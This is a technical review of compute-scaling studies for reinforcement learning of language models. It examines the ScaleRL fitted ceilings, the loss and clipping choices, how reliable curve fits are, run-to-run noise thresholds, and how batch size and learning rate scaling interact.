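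Because the ceilings were so close, Khatri and colleagues set A to the average across the runs and refitted the curves to compare efficiency. CISPO had B = 2.01 and DAPO's loss had B = 1.77. Going from half the total gain to 90% of it therefore takes 3.0 times the compute with CISPO and 3.5 times with DAPO's loss. A team would notice that difference in its costs, but the evidence for it is weak. ScaleRL has B = 1.92 when A is free to vary, so other details of the fit or the run can move B by more than a third of the difference between the two losses' B values.

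The ceiling effects may vanish because the new loss and the precision fix address the same problem. Rounding errors push ρ up or down at random. DAPO's loss discards a token when ρ crosses a narrow bound, so these errors affect which tokens the model learns from. CISPO only scales the token's contribution by ρ, and a 13% error in ρ does little harm. Using 32-bit precision nearly eliminates the errors, which makes DAPO's narrow bound less of a problem. Either fix alone would then recover most of the lost performance, and adding the other would help little.

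The numbers fit this account. The precision fix alone took the starting recipe to 0.61, which is also ScaleRL's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also say that the fix brings large gains with GRPO-style losses but makes little difference to ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model.

A direct test of whether the two choices are substitutes would remove both at once. If they are, the ceiling should fall much further than it does when either is missing alone. The study already includes three of the four combinations (both present, and each one missing), so the test would take only one more run of 16,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the compute used in the whole study. Testing every combination of the seven choices in the table would take 128 runs and about 2 million GPU-hours.

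Instability is another possible explanation, and both could be true. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. With the precision fix it lasted about 6,000, and with CISPO about 7,000. A run that is close to breaking down may flatten early, which gives it a low fitted ceiling. If so, the single-change experiments partly measured how much each choice delayed a breakdown. With the other parts of ScaleRL keeping training stable, removing one part no longer caused a breakdown within 16,000 GPU-hours.

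Under either explanation, the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe. It also depends on the model. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from ScaleRL on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, performance got worse even though the recipe still used CISPO. They therefore advise keeping parts that look redundant at 8 billion parameters. The Scout result supports keeping the precision fix, but they report no such test on a larger model for most of the other parts.

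### Sensitivity to the clipping threshold

The comparison between losses also depends on each loss's clipping threshold. For DAPO's loss, Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.530 at an upper threshold of 0.26, but only 0.480 at 0.27. They interpreted this difference as a change in the ceiling itself.

A 0.05 drop in the ceiling is large for such a small change in the clipping threshold. With a threshold of 0.26, a token's probability can rise from 0.100 to 0.126 before clipping, and with 0.27 it can rise to 0.127. Random variation between runs may account for much of the drop. The 0.02 margin of error comes from three repeats of ScaleRL, which is a stable recipe. The paper reports no repeats for DAPO's loss, which became unstable after about 5,000 GPU-hours even at 0.26. Whether the threshold or chance caused the drop, the sweep shows that a single DAPO run gives an unreliable estimate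 of the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues tried caps of 4, 5 and 8 for CISPO and found no significant difference. This tolerance is useful in practice, but it probably arises because even a cap of 4 affects only tokens whose probability has more than quadrupled since the model wrote the rollout, which should be rare within eight updates. A cap close to 1 would be a harder test because it would affect more tokens.

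The thresholds in GSPO's original paper, on the order of 0.0001, did poorly on the 8-billion-parameter model, while 0.004 and 0.005 both did well. A team that copied the published setting would have underrated the method. Tuning did not stop several GSPO runs from diverging partway through training. On Scout, runs kept failing even after the researchers restarted them from a stable checkpoint, and the researchers found no bug when they looked for one.

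Robustness to hyperparameters is a better argument for CISPO than a higher ceiling. A well-tuned DAPO loss may reach an equally high ceiling within ScaleRL, but finding a good clipping threshold for it takes several compute-intensive runs, and the best value could change with the model.

### Longer answers and a larger model

Some changes did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe. These are the fitted values for several of the larger runs:

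| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

The standard runs allowed answers of about 14,000 tokens, most of it for reasoning. Increasing the limit to 32,000 raised the ceiling by 0.035 but more than quadrupled C_mid, because each rollout takes longer to generate. If both runs start from the same pass rate, the fitted curves cross at roughly 30,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. A team with only 16,000 GPU-hours would do better with the shorter limit.

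If the longer limit of 32,000 tokens also applies to the validation problems, some of the higher pass rate could come from the model thinking longer on them rather than from better training.

Scout activates 17 billion parameters per token and has 16 experts. Its ceiling was 0.10 above the smaller model's, and it overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Scout's size may explain these differences, but so may its different pretraining. Changing the model moved the ceiling more than changing any part of the recipe did in the leave-one-out runs.

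Training on maths and code together gave a smooth curve for each subject. The maths ceiling was 0.015 lower than in the maths-only run, a difference within the margin of error.

### How the competing recipes were set up

The study's best-known comparison is between ScaleRL and four recipes named after other developers. ScaleRL has the highest ceiling, but none of the four recipes is an exact copy of the one its developer used.

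The "DeepSeek" recipe uses GRPO's loss with both clipping thresholds at 0.2, averages the loss within each rollout, and alternates between generation and training. It became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a learning rate six times as high, a small KL penalty and much longer answers. The comparison therefore tests GRPO's loss in Khatri and colleagues' set-up and does not show what performance DeepSeek's own recipe would have reached.

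Khatri and colleagues took more care with the DAPO recipe. They set its upper threshold to 0.26 based on their own sweep, instead of using the 0.28 in the original DAPO paper. The original also replaces prompts whose rollouts all get the same score, which would have left some generators idle. They instead started with a larger batch of 1,280 rollouts and dropped the ones from such prompts, which left more than 768. They think this gave DAPO an advantage, if anything. The Magistral recipe, named after a Mistral model, is similar but uses PipelineRL.

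The MiniMax recipe combines CISPO with the precision fix and was also run with the larger batch. It is the closest to ScaleRL, and it was the other recipe whose longer run clearly followed its fitted curve.

As far as the paper reports, none of the rival recipes had its own learning-rate search. ScaleRL combines the choices that did best in earlier comparisons on the same model and problems, scored on the same 1,000 validation questions. This procedure favors ScaleRL somewhat. ScaleRL's large lead over the unstable GRPO recipe probably reflects a real weakness in that recipe at this scale, but a lead of two or three points over a carefully tuned rival would be less convincing.

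### Results from other groups

Tang and colleagues compared GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO on their 104-billion-parameter model, using the same learning rate and data for each. CISPO learned fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, which agrees with the finding that CISPO is efficient. But CISPO was also the most unstable, again followed by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO kept the model's outputs varied but did little to encourage longer reasoning.

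This conflicts with the ScaleRL study, in which CISPO was dependable and GSPO crashed. The different starting models may explain the conflict. Tang and colleagues trained directly from a pretrained model, while Khatri and colleagues started from one that had already learned to reason from examples. In a pretrained model, the tokens that begin a chain of reasoning are rare, and CISPO strongly amplifies rare tokens. The learning rate was also four times higher in the *Ring-Zero* experiments, and it was not tuned separately for each loss. Tang and colleagues still chose a CISPO-style loss for their main runs, adding a KL penalty in the first stage to keep it stable.

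*TIER* (2026) offers limited support, from a smaller experiment, for the view that such choices mostly affect speed. It trained Qwen3-8B to use software tools with DAPO and two versions of GRPO, under identical hyperparameters. DAPO reached a training reward of about 0.9 within 100 steps, while ordinary GRPO's reward stalled before rising sharply. All three had high rewards by step 500. However, the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference in ceilings, because the task was easy enough for rewards to approach their maximum.

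Model size may change which loss is best. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared many training methods, including GSPO and CISPO, and found that rankings reversed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best loss at 8 billion parameters may therefore not be the best on a much larger model.

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues) questions whether a recipe needs so many parts. Its simple recipe used the same hyperparameters for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, which averaged 54.5% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks with half the compute of more elaborate methods. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps. These results agree with the leave-one-out runs, in which no single part was essential to the ceiling, but models this small provide little evidence about the instabilities that appeared on Scout.

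A more basic objection is that the study used a narrow range of data. Interconnects notes that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples lets 8-billion-parameter models solve most of the problems in datasets like Polaris-53K, and calls for repeating the study on other data. Training choices that help a model learn from rare successes might matter much more on harder problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same S-shaped curve on different data and a different model, Qwen3-14B. They fitted both the curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two GRPO runs, then continued training to step 350. The run on 48,000 maths problems stayed closer to the straight line and showed no clear ceiling. In the other run, which added 5,000 coding problems, average performance levelled off much as the S-shaped curve had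 predicted. The two formulas had often been nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps.

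## How the choice of fit changes the estimated ceiling

The estimated ceilings in the ScaleRL experiments depend on which formula the researchers fitted and which part of each run they included. Khatri and colleagues checked this on their 100,000 GPU-hour run. They fitted a power law with a ceiling, A − D / C^B, and their S-shaped saturating curve to the same data, which ended at 50,000 GPU-hours.

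| Start of the fitted range | Ceiling, power law | Ceiling, saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 GPU-hours | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The run levelled off near 0.65, so the power law's ceiling of 1.00 is wrong. The power law estimated the ceiling correctly only when fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

Only two or three of roughly 36 points account for the change from 1.00 to 0.74. The run took 7,400 steps and was evaluated every 100 steps, so evaluations were about 1,350 GPU-hours apart. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 therefore removes very few points.

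### Why the power law overshoots

In a power law with a ceiling, each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, always by the same factor f = 2^(−B). If the latest doubling added a gain g, the gain still to come is

g × f / (1 − f)

If the latest doubling added 5 percentage points, then another 5 points remain with f = 0.5, 20 with f = 0.8, and 45 with f = 0.9. A small error in f can therefore change the estimated ceiling a lot, especially when the gains are shrinking slowly.

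According to the real run's fitted saturating curve (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the four doublings from 2,500 to 40,000 GPU-hours added 13%, 25%, 27% and 16% of the total gain, so the gain per doubling rose and then fell. A power law cannot reproduce this pattern. The closest it can get is a series of nearly equal gains, which needs an f close to 1 and therefore a very high ceiling. Leaving out the slow early part makes the gains look more like a shrinking series, so the estimated ceiling falls.

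This is a good reason to prefer the saturating curve for runs that start slowly, but it doesn't show that the curve is accurate at compute levels nobody has reached.

### The fitting procedure

Khatri and colleagues found it hard to fit A, B and C_mid together, so they used a grid search. They paired each value of A from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They fitted B alone for each of the 7,100 pairs, then kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

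The limits of the grid matter when the data only weakly constrain the ceiling. A run whose best fit lies at 0.90 would be reported as 0.800, the grid's upper limit, and a reader might mistake that for a measurement. The longest run's estimated ceiling of 0.645 is far from both limits, so they did not produce it.

They also left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs, which is about one pass through the training problems. During this period, the score rises quickly and almost in a straight line before it begins to follow the S-shaped curve. They chose the cutoff by trial. A later cutoff left too few points, and an earlier one included noise from unstable recipes.

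The cutoff hardly mattered for the longest run, since fitting from zero to 50,000 GPU-hours also gave a ceiling of 0.645. Extending that fit to the full 100,000 GPU-hours raised the ceiling to 0.655 and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56. The change is small, but it shows that a slightly higher ceiling goes with a slower approach to it.

### What a 4,000 GPU-hour run can say about its ceiling

At about 1,000 steps per 1,500 GPU-hours, a single-change run of 4,000 GPU-hours completes about 2,670 steps and 26 evaluations. The fit excludes the first ten evaluations, which leaves 16 points to estimate three parameters. A run of 3,500 GPU-hours leaves 13 points.

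Each point is also noisy. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance in the attempts alone gives an evaluation a standard error of up to 0.004. (The choice of problems adds a further error of up to 0.015, but this shifts all the recipes in roughly the same way and so mostly cancels when comparing them.)

The table below shows why this is a problem. The middle curve uses ScaleRL's published coefficients and an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30. The other two are invented curves, chosen to stay close to it between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours.

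| GPU-hours | A = 0.57, B = 2.29, C_mid = 2,195 | A = 0.61, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542 | A = 0.70, B = 1.55, C_mid = 3,480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.380 | 0.383 | 0.385 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.419 |
| 3,000 | 0.481 | 0.479 | 0.477 |
| 4,000 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| 8,000 | 0.557 | 0.579 | 0.614 |
| 16,000 | 0.567 | 0.601 | 0.666 |

Up to 4,000 GPU-hours, both invented curves stay within about 0.003 of the middle one, which is less than the possible noise in one evaluation. Sixteen evaluations therefore provide only weak evidence for distinguishing the curves, even though their ceilings range from 0.57 to 0.70. By 8,000 GPU-hours, the outer curves are nearly 0.06 apart, and the correct one would be easy to identify.

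The formula explains the trade-off. Around the midpoint, the score rises by about (A − R0) × B / 4 for each unit of ln C, so a run that covers only this region measures the product of the total gain and the steepness. The products for the three curves are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.62. A run that has not even reached its midpoint follows approximately

R0 + (A − R0) × (C / C_mid)^B

In that case the data determine B and the ratio (A − R0) / C_mid^B, but not the total gain (A − R0) and the midpoint (C_mid) separately. With B = 2, doubling the total gain and multiplying C_mid by 1.41 gives almost the same early curve. Estimating A requires data from the bend towards the plateau, and a short run may contain little of it.

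### Two formulas on the same Qwen3 runs

The straight line that Cheng and colleagues compared with the saturating curve is

R(C) = R0 + b × ln(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score R0. This log-linear formula has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for any score that cannot exceed 100%.

They scored their two Qwen3-14B runs, one trained on maths and the other on maths and code, on separate benchmarks instead of a held-out sample of the training problems. The benchmarks were MATH500 and two years of the AIME for maths, LiveCodeBench for programming and ACPBench for planning. In the fit, they fixed R0 at the original model's measured score and let A take any value from 0 to 1.

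Over the first 200 steps, with compute measured in GPU-hours, the saturating curve explained 86% to 99% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark, and the straight line explained 85% to 98%. The straight line fit slightly better in three of the ten cases.

The fitted ceilings were much less consistent. The next table gives them in percent, with compute measured first in GPU-hours and then in training steps. The last two columns are predictions for step 350, calculated here from the study's step-based coefficients and its scores for the original model.

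| Training data | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling (GPU-hours) | Ceiling (steps) | Saturating curve at step 350 | Straight line at step 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 | 87.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 38.2 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| Maths | LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
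| Maths | ACPBench | 66.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Maths and code | MATH500 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 54.9 |
| Maths and code | AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Maths and code | ACPBench | 72.1 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 78.6 |

The ceilings of exactly 100% come from the limit on A. On LiveCodeBench, the maths-only run rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, and the GPU-hour fit put its midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours. The scores were still rising without a clear bend, so the fit set A to the highest value allowed. The 100% ceiling is therefore not evidence that training on maths alone would eventually solve every programming problem.

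The choice of compute measure can also change the estimated ceiling. For the run on maths and code, the LiveCodeBench ceiling is 48.5% when the horizontal axis is GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is steps. The midpoint is at roughly twice the compute of the fitted run in the GPU-hour fit, and at step 57 of 200 in the step fit. The scores are the same in both fits, but the points are spaced differently because later steps take more GPU-hours as answers get longer. On AIME 2024, the step-based ceiling is slightly below the score the model had reached at step 200.

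Cheng and colleagues plot the results of continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute, but give no error figures. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, but in the other run the saturating curve did better on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, where the straight line increasingly overestimated scores. Both formulas were more reliable on the mathematics benchmarks than on programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

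For the maths-only run, the formulas' predictions in the table never differ by more than 3 points at step 350. An AIME evaluation consists of 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, which gives it a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the straight line's more accurate predictions for this run are only weak evidence against a plateau. In the other run, the predictions for AIME 2024 differ by more than 9 points, so the saturating curve's success there is more convincing.

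The study also derives both formulas from a simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which training makes the language model choose valid strategies more often. Over a narrow range of compute, either formula approximates the simplified model's learning curve, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range. Neither formula is always more accurate. In one example, where the chance of choosing a valid strategy rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the error is at most 4.9 percentage points for the saturating curve and 1.75 for the straight line. The derivation explains why both formulas fit well, but it does not justify treating A as the final score, because the value of A that fits best over a narrow range may differ from the score at which training ends. Cheng and colleagues also warn against reading their fitted values as long-run ceilings.

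### Removing data from a finished run

A researcher can test an estimated ceiling without more training by deleting some of the data and fitting again. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, did this for a model that learns to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. One copy of the model generates practice problems related to theorems the model has not yet proved, another tries to solve them, and a third, the Guide, scores the quality of the problems.

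They fitted the saturating curve to the share of 3,323 target theorems that the model had proved at least once, measuring compute by the number of generated attempts. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6%. When they fitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, the ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they advise caution about differences smaller than that.

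That threshold is too generous. The random halves all come from one run, so comparing them doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. The measure is also cumulative and can never fall, so neighbouring points are very similar and deleting every other one loses little information. Deleting the end of the run is a harder test because it removes the part that shows the plateau.

This matters for their comparison with and without the Guide, which gave fitted ceilings of 67.1% and 65.5%. If each ceiling has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a 1.6-point gap could easily arise by chance. The better evidence for the Guide is that the version with it had proved more theorems at every stage of training. The full method's 7% lead in fitted ceiling over ordinary reinforcement learning is well outside this error. Bailey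 and colleagues use fitted ceilings to supplement long runs, not replace them, which seems right.

In both this study and the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the saturating curve gave a slightly lower ceiling when it was fit to less of the run. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a ceiling from an unfinished run may be a little too low even when the fit looks excellent.

### When two ceilings really differ

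Repeating the whole run is the most direct way to measure the error. Khatri and colleagues did three ScaleRL runs, found that the fitted ceiling varied by at most ±0.015, and rounded this up to get their margin of 0.02.

A difference of 0.02 is too small to distinguish two recipes that were each run once. If ±0.015 is the distance from the average, two runs of the same recipe could differ by 0.03. The standard deviation between runs is then 0.013 to 0.015, and that of the difference between two runs is about 0.02. By the usual 95% standard, two single runs should differ by about 0.04 before the difference is attributed to the hyperparameter. Even this threshold assumes that three runs are enough to measure the standard deviation, which is optimistic.

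With three runs of each setting, the threshold falls to a little over 0.02. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, one such comparison would take 96,000 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of the study's total compute.

Llama-4 Scout's ceiling is 0.10 higher than the smaller model's, well above the 0.04 threshold. The gain of 0.035 from allowing longer answers is just below the threshold, although the longer run's observed scores also ended up higher. The threshold also makes the negative results less conclusive, because when removing a choice from ScaleRL changed the ceiling by less than 0.02, chance could still have hidden a real effect of 0.03.

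The threshold applies only to runs about as informative as the three repeats. The researchers fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each repeat, which gives about 43 evaluations and covers 90% of the total gain. The single-change runs had about 16 evaluations and, with ScaleRL's coefficients, would have covered 70% of the gain. The precision fix and the change in DAPO's clipping threshold both shifted the fitted ceiling by more than 0.04, but at least some of the runs used to measure these shifts were short or close to breaking down. The size of both effects is uncertain because nobody has measured how much the fitted ceiling varies between repeats of such runs.

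## Batch size and learning rate in reinforcement learning of language models

In the Qwen3-14B runs on maths and code, plotting performance against training steps instead of GPU-hours lowered the fitted ceiling for code by ten points. Comparisons of batch sizes depend even more on the choice of horizontal axis, because batch size determines how many rollouts a step uses and how long it takes. A large batch can look better than a small one per update, worse per rollout and better per hour.

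### Progress per rollout and rollouts per hour

At Tencent, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, split the speed of learning into two factors:

progress per hour = progress per rollout × rollouts per hour

The time needed to reach a target score is the number of rollouts needed divided by throughput, the number of rollouts processed per hour. The number of rollouts needed depends on the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and throughput depends on the hardware and software. A larger batch therefore saves time only if it increases throughput by a larger factor than it increases the number of rollouts needed. If throughput increases by a factor of 1.3 but the number of rollouts needed increases by a factor of 1.6, training takes 1.23 times as long.

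Larger batches raise throughput even on the same GPUs, mainly by making text generation more efficient. To add one token to every unfinished rollout, the GPUs have to read the model's weights from memory. When few rollouts are in progress, this takes most of the time, and additional rollouts can share the same read. Training gains much less because it already processes enough tokens at once to keep the GPUs busy.

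In the Tencent runs with GRPO, doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts made generation take 1.53 times as long and the weight update 2.06 times as long. Generation throughput therefore rose by 31%. At 512 prompts, it was only 36% higher than at 128.

### The reason for a square-root rule

Changing the batch size without changing the learning rate also changes how much the model learns from each rollout. Li and colleagues set the rate with the rule

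η(B) = η₀ × √(B / B₀)

where η₀ is a learning rate that works at a reference batch size B₀. Quadrupling the batch doubles the rate. They take the rule from earlier theoretical work on the Adam optimizer, and a simplified argument shows where the square root comes from.

Suppose that each gradient has a useful part of size s and random noise of size σ/√B, since averaging over B rollouts reduces noise by √B. Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates, this is about σ/√B, so each update moves the weights in the useful direction by about η × s × √B / σ. A budget of N rollouts allows N/B updates, and the total useful movement is

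(N/B) × η × s × √B / σ = N × η × s / (σ × √B)

Over N samples, a run's progress stays constant if the learning rate η grows as the square root of the batch size B. The random movement also stays constant, because each update adds a random step of about η, and N/B of these steps add up to about η × √(N/B). Runs with different batch sizes should then make the same progress with the same amount of noise.

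The argument no longer holds once the batch is so large that the useful part dominates the gradient. Averaging more rollouts then hardly changes the update, so only much larger steps can make up for having fewer updates, and those may destabilize training.

Li and colleagues call a family of settings approximately batch-size invariant if

|J_B(N) − J_B₀(N)| ≤ ε

at every N in the measured range, where J_B(N) is the expected score after N rollouts with batch size B, and ε is a chosen tolerance. They used a band of ±1 percentage point as a visual guide. The property is local, so a new model, dataset or reward needs a new test.

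### A sweep from 64 to 4,096 prompts

They tested the rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using 4,853 mathematics problems and 8 rollouts per prompt. The score was the average over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The reference learning rate was 1e-6 at 128 prompts.

With the learning rate adjusted by the rule, runs with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts followed nearly the same curve when plotted against rollouts, but runs with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts departed from it. The table shows how much training each run needed to reach a score of 77%. Rollout counts exclude groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since the system discarded these before training.

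| Prompts per batch | Learning rate | Updates | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71e-6 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1.00e-6 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.41e-6 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2.00e-6 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.83e-6 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.00e-6 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.66e-6 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, rate not raised | 1.00e-6 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

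The best batch size depends on what the horizontal axis measures. A batch of 4,096 prompts needs the fewest updates (6), a batch of 64 needs the fewest rollouts, and a batch of 1,024 takes the fewest hours, 29% less time than the reference.

The run in the last row doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate. It needed 17% fewer updates than the reference run, so a plot against updates would make the larger batch look like an improvement. But it needed 67% more rollouts and 42% more time. The simplified argument predicts an increase of about 41% in rollouts for this change. The measured increase is somewhat larger, though it could be anywhere from 50% to 67% because of the gap between evaluations.

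The coarse spacing of the evaluations affects the other rows as well. Four batch sizes share the figure of 122,880 rollouts because the researchers evaluated them at that point, and the true numbers could differ noticeably. The 256-prompt run had scored only 76.7% by then, 0.3 points short of the target, and Li and colleagues place its crossing between 60 and 80 updates. If it needed all 80, it would have taken about 12.7 hours, longer than the reference. The shortfall is well within the noise of the evaluation, whose standard error could be as high as 1 point, but that noise also makes the time saved at 256 prompts uncertain.

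The results for 512 and 1,024 prompts are more reliable because both runs had passed 77% by 122,880 rollouts. The 2,048-prompt run had already reached 79.6% at its listed 196,608 rollouts, so it may have needed fewer. The paper reports no repeated runs.

Batch size can therefore change the efficiency measured from a scaling curve even when the model learns equally well from each rollout. If the curve is plotted against GPU-hours, the 1,024-prompt run would have a lower C_mid than the reference only because its GPUs generated text more efficiently. That advantage could shrink or disappear on other hardware.

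### The critical batch

The point at which larger batches stop paying off is the critical batch. In the standard model from earlier work on large-batch training, the number of updates needed to reach a target is

K(B) = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

A run with batch size B needs K_min × (1 + B_crit/B) updates, where K_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. Multiplying by B gives the number of rollouts, K_min × (B + B_crit). At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run needs 10% more rollouts than the minimum. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum number of both rollouts and updates.

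Li and colleagues define the critical batch size as the smallest tested size that needs at most twice as many updates as the size that needs the fewest. By this definition, the critical batch size in the table is 2,048 prompts, or 16,384 rollouts. But going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts still halved the number of updates needed, so testing a batch of 8,192 prompts could have produced a higher estimate.

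Gradient measurements provide separate evidence of a limit. If noise dominates, the gradient's size should fall as B^(−0.5), where B is the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the fitted exponent was −0.468, close to the predicted −0.5. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, the size fell by only 18% instead of the expected 29%, so averaging over more prompts was removing less noise.

The experiment's setup could have affected this limit. The researchers applied the square-root rule at every batch size but did not search for the best learning rate at the largest ones, so better settings might have extended the range. They also held Adam's other settings fixed, and its running averages have little time to settle in a run of 6 or 12 updates. The dataset may matter too, because a batch of 4,096 prompts is equivalent to 84% of the 4,853 training problems. A larger and more varied dataset could have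 more noise left to average out.

A second experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the language model to predict rewards. With one rollout per prompt, training curves were similar for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts but differed at 4,096. The GRPO curves remained similar up to 8,192 rollouts, so a batch size limit measured in one setting does not reliably predict the limit in another. The critic's gradient hardly shrank as the batch grew, which suggests that the critic may need a different batch size from the language model.

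### ScaleRL's larger batches

The Tencent runs stopped at a fairly early target. Khatri and colleagues trained for much longer and reported that larger batches learn more slowly but reach a higher ceiling. These are their fitted values for three batch sizes:

| Rollouts per batch | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

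(One passage describes the largest batch as 2,048 prompts, but the introduction calls it 2.5 times the usual size, which fits 2,048 rollouts.)

If the runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the curves for batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. The smaller batch leads 0.60 to 0.53 at 16,000 GPU-hours, and the larger one leads 0.64 to 0.61 at 100,000. Khatri and colleagues also found that with smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, even while the validation score kept rising.

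These results are harder to interpret because all three runs probably used the same learning rate. The study usually uses 5e-7 and doesn't mention changing it in the batch-size results or the appendix on downstream performance. Under the square-root rule, a rate of 5e-7 at 768 rollouts corresponds to 8.2e-7 at 2,048.

The fixed learning rate could explain part of the slower learning. Increasing the batch size 2.7-fold without changing the learning rate should require about 1.6 times as many rollouts according to the simplified argument, or up to 2.1 times if the penalty measured at Tencent applies to each doubling. C_mid rose 4.3-fold, so the fixed learning rate probably does not account for all of the slowdown.

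The cause of the higher ceiling is also unclear. If the square-root rule holds, a batch of 2,048 at a learning rate of 5e-7 should behave like a batch of 768 at 3.1e-7. The ceiling may therefore have risen because each update was less noisy relative to the learning rate, and lowering the rate at the original batch size might have had the same effect. Because the experiment kept the learning rate fixed as the batch grew, it doesn't establish that small batches have a lower ceiling when the rate is tuned for each batch size.

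Some indirect evidence suggests that batch size matters independently of the learning rate. For the A2C agent, the best batch size still grew with compute when researchers tuned the two together. The Tencent result suggests otherwise, since all three of Khatri and colleagues' batch sizes lie within the range where the GRPO runs stayed aligned. But the Tencent comparison covered only roughly the first 160,000 rollouts, while the 100,000 GPU-hour run used about 15 million. Runs with different batch sizes could learn equally well at first and still reach different plateaus.

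The measured difference in ceilings, 0.035, is also slightly below the 0.04 threshold for comparing two single runs. To settle the question, researchers could do one run with a batch size of 768 and a learning rate of 3.1e-7, and another with a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 8.2e-7. Both runs would need to continue well past 38,000 GPU-hours.

The choice of axis also affects one of the study's arguments about exploration. Khatri and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, for batches of 768 and 2,048. The two curves were nearly identical per update, although the larger batch did much better on downstream benchmarks, so they concluded that entropy is an unreliable predictor of performance. But after the same number of updates, the larger-batch run has used 2.7 times as many rollouts. Its entropy therefore falls more slowly per rollout, and this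 may have contributed to its better performance.

### Comparing constant, linear and square-root scaling

Li and colleagues compared the square-root rule with a fixed learning rate only at 256 prompts. A more demanding test comes from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They first searched for the best learning rate at a batch of 1,024 rollouts and chose 1e-6. They then increased the batch to 8,192 and tried three rates:

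| Rule | Learning rate at 8,192 rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0e-6 | Slower learning |
| Square root | 2.8e-6 | Faster learning without instability |
| Linear | 8.0e-6 | Unstable |

The Tencent sweep used the same learning rate, 2.8e-6, for a batch of 8,192 rollouts on a different model, and that run stayed on the common curve. Both studies support the rule as a good starting point for batches of this size.

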